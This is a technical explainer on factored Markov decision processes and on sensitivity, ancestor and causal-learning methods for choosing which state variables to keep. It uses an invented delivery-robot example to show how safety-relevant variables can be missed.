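# Finding Safety-Relevant State Features in Factored Markov Decision Processes by Sensitivity Analysis

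## Factored Markov decision processes and a worked example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of decisions made one step at a time under uncertainty. At each step the environment is in some state, a decision-maker picks an action, and the environment moves to a random next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. Researchers in robotics, operations research and artificial intelligence use MDPs for planning. In a factored MDP, each state is a list of variable values, such as battery level, location and whether the floor is wet, and the model specifies transition probabilities for each variable instead of for each whole state.

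Sensitivity analysis on such a model measures how much each variable changes the chance of reaching the goal. These measurements can guide the choice of variables for a smaller, abstract model, which takes less computation to plan with. However, the method can overlook variables that matter for safety, because a variable may hardly affect the chance of reaching the goal and still contribute to an accident. A ranking by goal success will put such a variable near the bottom, especially if the accident occurs only when two rare conditions coincide.

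### States, policies and two probabilities

An MDP has a finite set of states $S$, a finite set of actions $A$ and a transition function $P$, where $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$ when the decision-maker takes action $a$ in state $s$. The usual definition adds a numerical reward for each state and action, and the decision-maker tries to collect as much reward as possible. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs*, define MDPs this way but note that the objective can also be the probability of eventually reaching a target set of states, possibly while avoiding undesirable ones. The second kind of objective is the relevant one here.

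The Markov assumption is the requirement that only the present state matters. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 2011; first published in 1999) points out that this is a property of the model and need not hold in the world. If a system's future depends on its last few states, a modeller can include those in the present state, which restores the assumption but makes the model larger.

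A policy assigns an action to each state. Once the policy is in place, every run of the process is a random sequence of states, and one can ask where it ends up. Let $G$ be the set of goal states and $H$ the set of unsafe states, with no state in both. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026), in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems*, work with first hitting times: $\tau_G$ is the step at which a run first enters $G$, or infinity if it never does, and $\tau_H$ is the same for $H$. Under a policy $\pi$,

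$$\text{goal probability} = P^{\pi}(\tau_G < \tau_H), \qquad \text{harm probability} = P^{\pi}(\tau_H < \infty).$$

The first formula excludes runs that reach the goal only after causing harm. Omidi and colleagues also assume that both sets are absorbing, meaning that a run that enters one never leaves it, so the goal probability is the probability of ever reaching $G$. If a robot could continue after a crash, the model would need an extra yes/no variable to record the crash.

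Two models can have the same probability of reaching the goal set $G$ but different probabilities of reaching the harm set $H$, because a run can miss both sets. For example, a robot that breaks down in a cupboard has neither delivered nor hurt anyone. Reaching and avoiding are complementary only when they refer to the same set. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines the avoidance probability of a target set as one minus the probability of reaching it, so a policy that maximises one minimises the other.

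Omidi and colleagues maximise the goal probability among policies whose harm probability stays within a limit. Their three-state example shows that such a limit can change which kind of policy is best. From the start state, one action leaves the state unchanged with probability 0.9 and otherwise ends the run, either at the goal or in harm. The other action does nothing. Suppose that one ending in ten is harmful and that the limit on harm is 0.09. A policy that takes the first action with any constant positive probability per step eventually ends the run, so its harm probability is 0.1, which exceeds the limit. The only permitted policy of this kind does nothing forever and never reaches the goal. A policy that randomises once at the start does much better. With probability 0.9 it takes the first action at every step, and otherwise it never takes that action. Its harm probability is 0.09 and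 its goal probability is 0.81.

### Why the number of states explodes

A model built from variables has one state for every combination of their values. The survey's running example is an office robot that fetches coffee, delivers mail and tidies a laboratory. Its state has six features: the robot's location (five values), the laboratory's tidiness (five values), and four yes/no features for whether mail is waiting, the robot is holding mail, coffee has been requested, and the robot is holding coffee. The model therefore has $5 \times 5 \times 2^4 = 400$ states, and the full table of transition probabilities for a single action has $400^2 = 160{,}000$ entries.

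Each additional yes/no variable doubles the number of states and quadruples the size of the transition table. With $M$ such variables there are $2^M$ states, so twenty variables give just over a million states and more than a trillion transition entries per action. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* (2013) calls this problem the "curse of dimensionality", a term from the mathematician Richard Bellman.

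Boutilier and colleagues observe that operations researchers often craft a model by hand and leave out features that seem irrelevant. Automated planning research is aimed at users who lack the expertise to do this, so the choice of variables has to be based on the model itself.

### The factored form

Most of the 160,000 entries repeat a few facts. For example, moving along a corridor has no effect on whether someone has asked for coffee, and a flat table repeats that fact many times. In *Exploiting Structure in Policy Construction*, Boutilier, Dearden and Goldszmidt (1995) used such regularities to develop structured policy iteration, an algorithm that constructs optimal policies without listing every state. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, credit the 1995 paper with the first proposal to represent a large MDP in factored form.

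Write a state as a list of values $s = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$, and let $x_i'$ be the value of variable $i$ at the next step. The parents of $x_i'$ are the variables whose present values influence it directly. The transition probability is then a product with one factor per variable:

$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P\big(x_i' \mid \text{parents}(x_i'),\, a\big).$$

In *Neural Bayesian Networks for Modular and Scalable Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Briglia and Mariani (2026) use the same formula and count the action among the parents.

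The usual way to draw this product is as a two-slice dynamic Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a graph of random variables joined by arrows, without cycles, in which each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. The two-slice version has one column of nodes for the current variables and another for the same variables one step later, with an arrow from each parent to the variable it influences. Leaving out an arrow assumes that the earlier variable does not help predict the later one over a single step once the other current values are known. The earlier variable may still influence the later one over several steps, through other variables. A variable's ancestor set contains every variable that influences it directly or indirectly.

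Guestrin and colleagues illustrate the form with four computers in a ring and an administrator who can reboot one machine per step. Each machine either works or has failed, and its parents are its own current status and that of the machine before it. If the administrator does nothing, a working machine is still working at the next step with probability 0.95 if the machine before it works, and 0.475 if that machine has failed. A failed machine recovers with probability 0.0475 if the machine before it works, and 0.0238 if that machine has failed. When all four machines work, the probability that all four work at the next step is $0.95^4 \approx 0.815$. When only the first has failed, it is $0.0475 \times 0.475 \times 0.95 \times 0.95 \approx 0.020$. Four tables of four numbers each determine all 256 entries of the flat transition matrix for doing nothing.

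In general, a factored model with $M$ yes/no variables, each with at most $L$ parents, needs on the order of $M \cdot 2^L$ numbers (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, *Planning Under Uncertainty*). This grows exponentially with the number of parents but only linearly with the number of variables. Twenty variables with three parents each need 160 numbers, compared with a trillion for the flat table. The office robot example needs 66 numbers if the robot only circles the building and 118 if it also delivers coffee on its way, because location and coffee then influence each other.

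*Planning Under Uncertainty* also contains a small network with a subtler kind of structure. A variable A has two parents, its own previous value and that of a variable B. If B was 0, A becomes 1 with probability 0.4 whatever A was before. If B was 1, the probability is 0.3 or 0.2, depending on A's previous value. So an arrow can be present in the diagram but have no effect in most situations.

The product formula holds only if the next values are independent of one another given the present state and the action. The survey gives a case where they are not. The office robot has a 0.3 chance of spilling its coffee when it leaves the hallway, and whenever it loses the coffee it has a 0.5 chance of losing any mail it carries. For a robot that carries both, the chance of losing both is $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$. Modelling the two losses as independent, with the correct individual probabilities of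 0.3 and 0.15, would give 0.045, less than a third of the true value. One remedy is to add an arrow between the two variables within the second column, and the other is to merge them into a single variable, which makes the table larger but keeps the simple product.

Tables also require variables with finitely many values. For a continuous variable such as battery charge, the modeller must either bin the values, which loses some information, or use another kind of conditional distribution. Briglia and Mariani take the second option, replacing the tables with neural networks and keeping the graph and the product unchanged.

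Planning can still be hard when the description is compact. Guestrin and colleagues note that exact methods typically compute a value for every state, and the number of states is exponential in the number of variables, however short the description. Reducing the number of variables can therefore still help.

### The delivery robot

The following example is invented, and its numbers come from no experiment. A robot has to carry a parcel down a corridor. Each run begins with independent random draws of four variables, which then keep their values until the run is over:

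- the battery is low with probability 0.2 and otherwise high;
- the floor is wet with probability 0.01;
- a person is in the corridor with probability 0.02;
- the parcel is red or blue, with probabilities that enter none of the calculations.

The robot makes one decision, "go" or "wait". With "go", it delivers the parcel with probability 0.95 on a high battery and 0.60 on a low one. If the floor is wet and a person is present, "go" first carries a 0.5 probability of a collision, which ends the run. If the robot avoids the collision, it delivers with the usual probability for its battery level. Choosing "wait" rules out collisions but lowers the delivery probability by 0.05.

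| Action | Battery | Wet floor and person together | Delivered | Collided | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| go | high | no | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| go | low | no | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 |
| go | high | yes | 0.475 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| go | low | yes | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| wait | high | yes or no | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| wait | low | yes or no | 0.55 | 0 | 0.45 |

A complete factored MDP also needs a variable that records the outcome, with the values pending, delivered, collided and failed. The goal states are those with the value delivered, and the unsafe states are those with the value collided. Delivered, collided and failed are all absorbing. Using a single outcome variable applies the merging remedy, since delivery and collision exclude each other and separate yes/no variables for them would not be independent.

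In the two-slice network, each of the four original variables has only its own previous value as a parent. The outcome's parents are its own previous value, the battery, the floor and the person. There are $2^4 \times 4 = 64$ states, so a flat table has 4,096 entries per action. The factored tables have 144, of which 128 belong to the outcome.

Consider the policy that always goes. Leaving collisions aside, the delivery probability is the average over the two battery levels:

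$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.60 = 0.76 + 0.12 = 0.88.$$

The wet floor and the person are independent, so they occur together with probability $0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.0002$. Half of those runs end in a collision, which gives the harm probability:

$$0.0002 \times 0.5 = 0.0001.$$

The battery is independent of both hazards, so the runs without a collision still deliver at the average rate of 0.88. The goal probability is therefore

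$$0.88 \times (1 - 0.0001) = 0.879912.$$

In a million runs, we would expect about 879,912 deliveries, 100 collisions and 119,988 runs that end with neither. A robot that always waits has a goal probability of 0.83 and a harm probability of zero.

Planning researchers have long tried to shrink models like this one before solving them. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* describes an earlier technique that analyses a problem and deletes its "irrelevant or marginally relevant variables". Whether a variable is marginal depends on the quantity being considered, and the delivery robot has two, one almost nine thousand times as large as the other. The choice of quantity can therefore affect which of the four variables (battery, floor, person and parcel colour) a smaller model must keep.

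## Tracing which variables can affect the goal or the harm

The simplest reason to leave a variable out of a smaller model is that it cannot affect the outcome. For example, no path of arrows leads from the colour of the delivery robot's parcel to a delivery or a collision. A variable with such a path is structurally relevant. Checking for a path gives a yes-or-no answer and requires only the arrows of the network, not the probabilities in its tables.

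### The backward algorithm

Simão, Jansen and Spaan (2021), in *AlwaysSafe*, find the relevant variables by working backwards from the outcome:

1. Start with the set of variables that the goal or cost function reads.
2. Add every parent of every variable in the set, under every action.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing.

In symbols, let $\mathrm{Pa}_a(X)$ be the parents of $X$ under action $a$, and let $\mathrm{Pa}(\Delta)$ be the union of these parent sets over all variables $X$ in $\Delta$ and all actions $a$. Then

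$$\mathrm{Anc}(\Delta) = \begin{cases} \Delta & \text{if } \mathrm{Pa}(\Delta) \subseteq \Delta, \\ \mathrm{Anc}\big(\Delta \cup \mathrm{Pa}(\Delta)\big) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Step 2 covers every action because a policy may choose any of them. The algorithm never has to list the states, and it needs at most $n$ rounds for a model with $n$ variables because each round except the last adds at least one variable.

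So far, the delivery robot's model has had a single outcome variable, with the battery among its parents. Starting from that variable, the algorithm would wrongly list the battery as relevant to collisions. To separate collision from delivery, the model can instead use three yes/no variables, which record whether the robot has made its decision, whether it has collided and whether it has delivered. Delivery and collision exclude each other, so the delivery variable needs an arrow from the new value of the collision variable, within the second column of the network. The algorithm follows this arrow like any other.

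| Start from | Round 1 adds | Round 2 adds | Round 3 adds | Never added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delivered | decision made, battery, collided | floor, person | nothing | parcel colour |
| collided | decision made, floor, person | nothing | | battery, parcel colour, delivered |

The algorithm removes parcel colour in both cases, leaving battery, floor and person for delivery, and only floor and person for collision. It keeps variables however weak their influence, so floor and person stay on the delivery list even though collisions lower the delivery probability by only 0.000088. If the robot could complete its delivery after a collision, the arrow from collision to delivery would disappear and both variables would drop off the delivery list. A modeller who cares about harm therefore has to run the algorithm from the harm as well.

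The ancestor set can include variables that have no effect, for instance because two influences cancel. If the network contains every real arrow, the set includes every variable that has an effect. A network learned from data may lack some arrows, so its ancestor set may miss some of these variables.

### AlwaysSafe

Simão and colleagues use the ancestor set to keep a reinforcement learning agent safe while it improves its policy by trial and error. They assume that the agent trains in the real environment, where mistakes have consequences.

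The formal model is a constrained MDP, which has a cost function $C$ alongside the reward function $R$. Over $T$ steps, the agent should solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} C_t\Big] \le \hat c,$$

where $\hat c$ is a limit on the expected total cost. If the cost of an action is the probability that it causes a collision at that step, the expected total cost is the harm probability over the $T$ steps. "Safe" here means that the average stays within the limit, so a safe policy can still have runs that end badly.

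Because cost and reward are separate, the cost can have far fewer ancestors than the reward. A state abstraction $\phi$ maps each state to an abstract state, and Simão and colleagues call it cost-model-irrelevant if merging states in this way loses nothing that matters for cost. Formally, whenever $\phi(s_1) = \phi(s_2)$, every action $a$ and every abstract state $\bar s$ must satisfy

$$C(s_1, a) = C(s_2, a) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar s)} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar s)} P(s' \mid s_2, a).$$

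The two merged states must have the same cost and the same chance of moving to each abstract state.

Keeping the ancestors of the cost and dropping everything else meets this definition. In the proof by Simão and colleagues, $s_1$ and $s_2$ are two states that agree on all the ancestors. Their costs are equal because the cost function reads only ancestors. For the transitions, take the product formula and sum over the next values of the dropped variables. The factors for those variables sum to one, which leaves

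$$\sum_{s' \in \phi^{-1}(\bar s)} P(s' \mid s_1, a) = \prod_{X_i \in \mathrm{Anc}(C)} P\big(\bar s[X_i] \mid s_1[\mathrm{Pa}_a(X_i)],\, a\big),$$

where square brackets pick out the values of the named variables. Every parent of an ancestor is itself an ancestor, so $s_2$ has the same values in those places and gives the same product. It follows that a policy that looks only at the ancestors has the same expected cost in the small model as in the full one.

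At the start of training, the agent has this small safety model, including its probabilities, but knows neither the full transition function nor the rewards. As it gathers data, it keeps a set of full models that contains the true one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. It then solves a linear program to find the policy and the model in this set that together give the highest expected reward, while keeping the cost, calculated in the safety model, within $\hat c$. The solution gives an abstract policy, which uses only the safety variables, and a ground policy, which uses the whole state.

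A two-feature example in the paper shows why the agent needs both features. After one step, the process is in a common state with probability 0.9 and in a rare state otherwise. Action $a$ has a cost of 1 in both states but earns a reward of 1 only in the common one. Action $b$ has no cost and earns a reward of 1 only in the rare one. The safety model merges the two states because they have the same costs. If expected cost is limited to 0.1, the abstract policy can take $a$ with probability at most 0.1, so its expected reward is at most $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. A policy that can tell the states apart can take $a$ with probability $1/9$ in the common state and never in the rare one, which gives an expected reward of 0.2 at the same expected cost.

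The ground policy can achieve this better solution, but it can also break the limit. The linear program tends to select optimistic models, so it might use a probability of 0.8 for the common state. The policy would then take action $a$ there with probability $0.1/0.8 = 0.125$, and the true expected cost would be $0.9 \times 0.125 = 0.1125$.

AlwaysSafe therefore tests the ground policy before using it. The agent computes the policy's highest expected cost over all the models in its set, and uses the abstract policy instead if that cost exceeds the limit. When the best policy's cost is exactly at the limit, even slight uncertainty makes the policy fail this test. A second version therefore solves the linear program again with lower and lower limits until the ground policy passes. If no policy can meet the lowered limit, the agent uses the abstract policy. Simão and colleagues prove that, with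 probability at least $1 - \delta$, neither version exceeds the limit on expected cost in any episode.

They tested the method on three small problems, averaging the results across 100 runs. They compared it with OptCMDP, an earlier optimistic algorithm without a safety model, developed by Yonathan Efroni and colleagues.

- The simplest problem had three states and a cost of 1 for each move, with a limit of 3 over six steps. The cost depended only on the action, so the safety model had a single state. OptCMDP broke the limit. Every version of AlwaysSafe kept to it, but only the version that lowers the limit reached the best permitted reward.
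- In the two-feature example, an untested ground policy broke the limit. The version with the plain test never got past the abstract policy. When the researchers cut its limit by 10%, it switched to the ground policy after about 500 episodes but still fell short of the best reward. Again only the version that lowers the limit reached it.
- In a 4 × 6 grid with a cliff, the agent paid a cost of 2 for each step next to the edge and 1 for each step two cells away, with a limit of 2 over 15 steps. OptCMDP broke the limit for hundreds of episodes. AlwaysSafe never did, and it also lost less reward while learning.

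The cliff result is weaker evidence for the abstraction than it looks. The cost depends on both coordinates, so the safety model dropped neither and gave AlwaysSafe the full dynamics from the start, while OptCMDP had to learn them. In all three problems, the researchers also used tighter confidence intervals than their theory calls for, so the proof does not strictly cover the ground policies they tested.

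More importantly, the method assumes that someone supplies a correct safety model. Simão and colleagues consider this reasonable, because nobody should deploy a learning agent without understanding the hazards. Their examples are a limit on a robot arm's consecutive movements, to prevent overheating, and a map that marks the stairs. They believe a partly known model would still be useful, but they did not test this. For the delivery robot, an expert who forgot about people in the corridor would put the chance of a collision on a wet floor at $0.02 \times 0.5 = 0.01$. The true chance is 0.5 if someone is there and zero otherwise. The proof would no longer apply, because the expert's list would lack one of the ancestors.

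### Arrows that matter only in some situations

The ancestor algorithm follows every arrow, including arrows that have an effect only for some values of another variable. In the robot's model, the person affects the collision only if the floor is wet. Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues (2013), in *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks*, developed a way to use such facts. A context $c$ assigns values to some of the variables, for example "the floor is dry". Variables $X$ and $Y$ are independent in context $c$, given other variables $Z$, if

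$$P(X \mid Z, c, Y) = P(X \mid Z, c)$$

for every combination of values with positive probability. An arrow from a parent to a child is vacuous in a context if the parent makes no difference to the child there. The method deletes all vacuous arrows and then looks for paths in what remains. With a dry floor, the arrow from the person to the collision goes, and the person is no longer relevant to harm.

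To find vacuous arrows quickly, Boutilier and colleagues store each probability table as a decision tree, which splits on one parent at a time and has a probability at the end of each branch. An arrow is vacuous if no branch consistent with the context splits on that parent, and a single pass through the tree is enough to check this. The check never labels a real influence vacuous, but it can miss some vacuous arrows. Suppose the collision tree splits first on whether the floor is wet. When the floor is dry, the collision probability is zero and the branch ends without splitting on the person, so the check identifies the person's arrow as vacuous. If the tree splits on the person first, every branch includes that split, and the check keeps the arrow even though all the dry branches end in zero. Keeping an unnecessary variable adds computing time but does not affect safety.

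The context also has to hold throughout a run. The robot's floor stays in the same condition, but if someone could spill water halfway through, the person would become relevant again.

An agent can create a context by restricting its own behaviour. In *CAMPs*, Chitnis, Silver and colleagues (2020) give the example of a household robot, for which the weather is irrelevant as long as the robot stays indoors. They train a neural network to choose such a restriction for each task, and the planner then uses only the variables that remain relevant under it. In the abstract model, any transition that breaks the restriction leads to an absorbing state with a reward of minus infinity, which discourages plans that break it. The resulting policy is usually worse. If the delivery robot commits to waiting, it can ignore the floor and the person, but its delivery probability falls from about 0.88 to 0.83.

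### Using the starting state

Known starting conditions can also make variables irrelevant. If the floor is dry at the start and cannot become wet, the floor variable has only one possible value. The planner can write that value into the tables and delete the variable. This also removes the person's influence on collisions.

*Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* gives an algorithm that finds such cases by working forwards. It starts with the initial value of each variable and repeatedly adds every value that some action could produce with positive probability, until nothing changes. It also records combinations of up to $K$ values that cannot occur together. The algorithm never rules out a reachable state, so an optimal policy for the reduced model is also optimal in the original from that start. A state counts as reachable however small its probability. If the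 start is drawn at random, as in the original robot example, and the floor is wet with probability 0.01, the floor stays in the model.

A larger $K$ rules out more states but takes longer. Suppose one action paints three parts and uses three litres of paint, and only three litres are left. Any two or three of the four parts can be painted together, but not all four, and only a check on combinations of four can detect that.

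The researchers tried the algorithm on a manufacturing problem with 31 yes/no variables, or about two billion states. Tracing relevance alone removed two variables. Using the starting state as well reduced the problem much more. In one case, where there was enough paint for only two parts, checking single values and then tracing relevance left 524,288 states, checking pairs left 397,312, and checking triples left 80. The running time rose from 0.04 seconds to about three minutes and then to nearly two hours. The researchers chose the starting states to make particular objectives unachievable, and they warn that the large gain from triples is specific to their example. They also expect little benefit in models where the process can eventually get from any state to any other.

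*Task Scoping* (Kumar, Fishman and colleagues, 2020) combines the backward and forward ideas for planning problems without randomness. Its procedure works back from the goal through the preconditions of actions, but skips any precondition that already holds at the start and that no remaining action can make false. In one example, an agent in a playroom has to frighten a toy monkey, which requires music, and turning on the music requires the lights. The room's temperature is irrelevant from any starting state, while the lights are irrelevant only if the music is already playing. In a Minecraft task, deleting irrelevant parts of the model cut a planner's time from over 57 minutes to just over three and a half.

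### When every variable is an ancestor

In many models, these methods remove few variables. In the ring of four computers from Guestrin and colleagues, for example, each machine has only two parents. But starting from any one machine, the backward algorithm adds its predecessor, then the predecessor's predecessor, and after three rounds it has included the whole ring. It would also eventually include every machine in a ring of a thousand.

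Chitnis and colleagues note that most variables can influence the reward under some sequence of actions, a point they credit to *Proximity-Based Non-uniform Abstractions for Approximate Planning* (Baum, Nicholson and Dix, 2014). That paper attributes this to human designers, who leave out irrelevant variables when specifying a problem, so nearly all the variables that remain matter. Results on standard test problems support this explanation. Kumar and colleagues had to add irrelevant material to problems from four of their five planning-competition domains before pruning could make a difference, and Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026), in *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, found that removing whole variables left 38% of their benchmarks unchanged. This is less of a problem for general-purpose models, such as the Minecraft one, because they were not designed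 for a particular task.

A yes-or-no test cannot separate strong influences from weak ones. Suppose one machine in the computer ring has failed, all the others are working, and the administrator does nothing. The failure halves the next machine's chance of working one step later. For the machine after that, the chance of working two steps later falls from 0.88 to about 0.67. The influence fades with distance around the ring, but the ancestor algorithm gives the same answer for every machine.

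Researchers who need a smaller model therefore consider how large each influence is. *Structured Reachability Analysis for Markov Decision Processes* describes an earlier method by Richard Dearden and Craig Boutilier that does this. In the manufacturing problem, wear on a part reduces the reward only slightly, so the method can ignore that reduction and delete the wear variable. Careful alignment can then no longer affect the reward in the model, so the method can delete that variable too. The resulting policy is usually not the best one, but the method gives a bound on the loss. Baum and colleagues report that in 1994 Ann Nicholson and Leslie Kaelbling proposed using sensitivity analysis to choose which variables to delete, and refining the model when more computing time was available.

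If the network is complete, the ancestor algorithm's only possible error is to keep variables that have no effect. Judging variables by the size of their effect instead of by paths, with a numerical cut-off, makes it possible to drop a variable that has a real effect, such as the floor or the person in the delivery robot's model.

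## Learning the dependencies from data

The ancestor algorithm takes each variable's parents as input. If nobody can supply them, a program can infer them from recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the next state. The inferred graph may contain spurious arrows or lack real ones. A real arrow is most likely to be missing when the dependency shows up only in rare situations.

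### Comparing sets of possible parents

Once a candidate set contains all of a variable's parents, adding further variables cannot improve the prediction of its next value. This suggests a simple procedure for each variable and action:

1. Choose a small set of candidate parents.
2. Group the transitions by the candidates' values, and count in each group how often each next value occurs.
3. Use these frequencies to predict fresh transitions, and measure the error.
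4. Keep the smallest set that no larger set clearly improves on.

In the ring of computers from Guestrin and colleagues, with an administrator who does nothing, the program predicts whether a working machine will still work one step later. Suppose the preceding machine works in half of the records. If the only candidate parent is the machine itself, the program always predicts 0.7125, the average of 0.95 and 0.475, and its mean squared error is about 0.205. Adding the preceding machine as a parent separates the two cases and lowers the error to 0.148. Adding a third machine leaves it at 0.148, so the program selects two parents.

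The search takes much more computation when parent sets are large. Twenty variables form 1,140 sets of three but 184,756 sets of ten. A set of $K$ variables with $d$ values each also has $d^K$ combinations of values, and the program needs enough transitions for each of them. The size of the largest parent set, called the in-degree, therefore mostly determines how much data the program needs.

Alexander Strehl, Carlos Diuk and Michael Littman addressed this problem in *Efficient Structure Learning in Factored-State MDPs* (2007). Schnitzer and colleagues credit that paper as the source of a stock-trading problem that researchers still use as a test. In this problem, a stock's chance of rising depends on the other stocks in its sector.

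Ten years later, Guo and Brunskill asked in *Sample Efficient Feature Selection for Factored MDPs* (2017) whether an agent could avoid learning the complicated parts of a model that do not affect its task. Their example is making tea in a room with a window. Predicting the sky may take many variables, but the tea depends only on the water temperature. Their algorithm, FS-EE (Feature Selection Explore and Exploit), starts with a guessed in-degree of $K = 1$ and raises the guess step by step. For each $K$, it tries to visit every combination of values for every set of $2K$ features a fixed number of times. If it cannot reach a combination in the expected time, at least one of its parent sets must be wrong.

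A "superset test" then checks for this mistake. A correct parent set gives the same predictions as any larger set that contains it, so a clear disagreement means the smaller set lacks a parent. If every candidate set for a feature fails, FS-EE drops the feature until the next increase in $K$. Without this test, FS-EE would have to keep at least one set even when all of them were wrong, because its other method of comparison only discards the worse of two candidates.

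Let $J$ be the in-degree of the features that the task needs, $n$ the total number of features and $|A|$ the number of actions. Guo and Brunskill prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, FS-EE finishes its work up to $K = J$ within

$$O\!\left(\frac{J^4\, T^{18}\, n^{4J+c}\, |A|^4\, d^{8J+c}\, R_{\max}^4}{\epsilon^6}\,\log(\cdots)\right)$$

steps, where $c$ is a constant and $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward. $T$ is the larger of two times: the expected number of steps to get between the two states furthest apart, and the number of steps a policy's average reward takes to settle. From $K = J$ onwards, the average reward is within $\epsilon$ of the best possible.

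The exponents in the bound contain $J$ rather than the in-degree of the whole model. With yes/no features, an in-degree of 2 instead of 5 makes the factor $d^{8J}$ about 17 million times smaller. However, the eighteenth power of $T$ makes the bound useless for estimating how much data a real project would need. The guarantee also concerns average reward, so FS-EE can miss an arrow that changes the reward by less than $\epsilon$.

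The experimental evidence is slight. In a toy problem with one necessary and two unnecessary features, feature selection improved the reward during the first 2,000 steps. The reward dipped when the algorithm raised $K$ and readmitted the dropped features, then caught up. Guo and Brunskill left out directed exploration in this experiment and ran the superset test only on data the agent happened to collect.

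### Causal dynamics learning

Instead of comparing whole sets, a program can test one arrow at a time. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction*, do this by predicting a variable's next value twice, with and without one of the current variables. To test the arrow from $x_i$ to $x_j'$, they calculate the conditional mutual information

$$I_{ij} = E\left[\log \frac{p(x_j' \mid s, a)}{p(x_j' \mid s_{-i}, a)}\right],$$

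where $s_{-i}$ is the current state without variable $i$. The expectation is an average over the collected transitions. It is zero if variable $i$ adds nothing to the prediction, and the method draws an arrow if it exceeds a threshold.

Training a separate model for each pair of variables would take too long, so Wang and colleagues train one neural network per predicted variable and mask individual inputs. The same network can then make predictions with or without any given input. They prove that one test per arrow is enough under several assumptions, including that the state is fully observable, that each variable influences its own next value, and that no arrows connect variables within the same time step. Splitting the delivery robot's single outcome variable into separate variables for collision and delivery would violate the last assumption.

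The method then builds a smaller model without using any goal. It keeps every variable that the agent's actions can influence, directly or indirectly, and every variable that affects those. With a correct graph, it would drop only the parcel's colour from the delivery robot's model. If the graph lacked the arrows from floor and person to collision, the method would drop those two variables as well.

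Wang and colleagues tested the method in two simulated environments. In the first, the colours of ten objects affected one another according to a hidden graph, and the method classified 99.1% to 100% of the possible arrows correctly. The second contained a robot arm, a movable cube, a fixed cube, a cube that drifted at random and three markers that had no effect on anything. Accuracy there was 90.2%, compared with 84.4% for an earlier method that penalises each additional arrow. The learned graphs also helped with unfamiliar states. When the researchers gave irrelevant variables values outside the training range, models that used every variable lost 60–90% of their accuracy in some of the complex environments, while the new method's accuracy hardly changed.

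The method missed many arrows despite the 90.2% figure, which is high because most pairs of variables have no arrow and are easy to classify. In the robot-arm environment, 98% of the arrows it drew were real, but it found only 61% of the real ones. Together these scores imply that it missed about 50 of roughly 135 real arrows. Wang and colleagues attribute many of the misses to infrequent contact with the fixed and drifting cubes, which can block the arm. So the missing arrows included some from obstacles, even after training on millions of transitions. The scores are also somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the final threshold by comparing the results with the true graph, which would not be available in practice.

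*Building Minimal and Reusable Causal State Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses two weaknesses of this approach. The earlier method keeps everything the agent can influence, even if a task needs only one object. It can also drop things that the agent cannot influence but ought to respond to, such as a traffic light. The new method, causal bisimulation modelling, tests which variables affect the reward and keeps only those and their ancestors in the learned causal graph. It can reuse this graph for every task in the same environment.

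The network also gives a score to each possible next value instead of producing the next value directly. Wang and colleagues expected this to cope better with sudden changes, such as a robot first touching an object. They compared the two kinds of prediction on the same data, using the true reward dependencies so that errors in learning the reward would not affect the result. The middle column gives the share of possible arrows each method classified correctly, and the last column gives the share of variables it correctly kept or dropped.

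| Task | Graph accuracy, direct → scored | Abstraction accuracy, direct → scored |
|---|---|---|
| pick up a block | 87.5% → 90.5% | 53.2% → 95.7% |
| stack blocks | 87.5% → 90.5% | 59.6% → 95.7% |
| use a tool to fetch a block | 82.6% → 85.5% | 80.0% → 98.8% |

Improving the graph's accuracy by three percentage points improved the abstraction by 19 to 42 points. A small gain can have this effect because one spurious arrow can make the ancestor algorithm include an irrelevant variable and all its ancestors. The smaller models also sped up learning. In the tool task, after 40,000 episodes, an agent using all the variables had learned only to grasp the tool, while one using the new method had got much further.

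Wang and colleagues note in an appendix that their scoring models tend to miss dependencies that are "necessary but happen infrequently", while the direct models tend to find spurious ones. Scoring models are therefore a good choice for saving computing time but may be a bad one for safety, because a missing dependency can hide a hazard, while a spurious one only adds work.

### Learning the probabilities when the arrows are known

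Even with a correct graph, the program has to estimate the probabilities in each variable's table. Schnitzer and colleagues replace each estimate with an interval that contains the true value with high confidence, which makes the model an interval MDP. Their planner then looks for the policy with the best result under the least favourable probabilities in the intervals. If every interval contains the true value, the policy's real result is at least as good as the calculated one.

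Attaching the intervals to individual variables requires much less data than attaching them to whole states. Consider a ring of ten computers, which has 1,024 states, and suppose the program has 1,024,000 transitions spread evenly over those states, all recorded while the administrator does nothing. A flat model has 1,000 transitions for each state. In the factored model, each machine's table has only four combinations of parent values, with 256,000 transitions for each.

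Schnitzer and colleagues also have to divide the permitted risk of error among all the unknown probabilities. In this example, the flat model has about a million unknown probabilities and the factored model has 80, so the interval for each probability can be narrower in the factored model at the same overall confidence.

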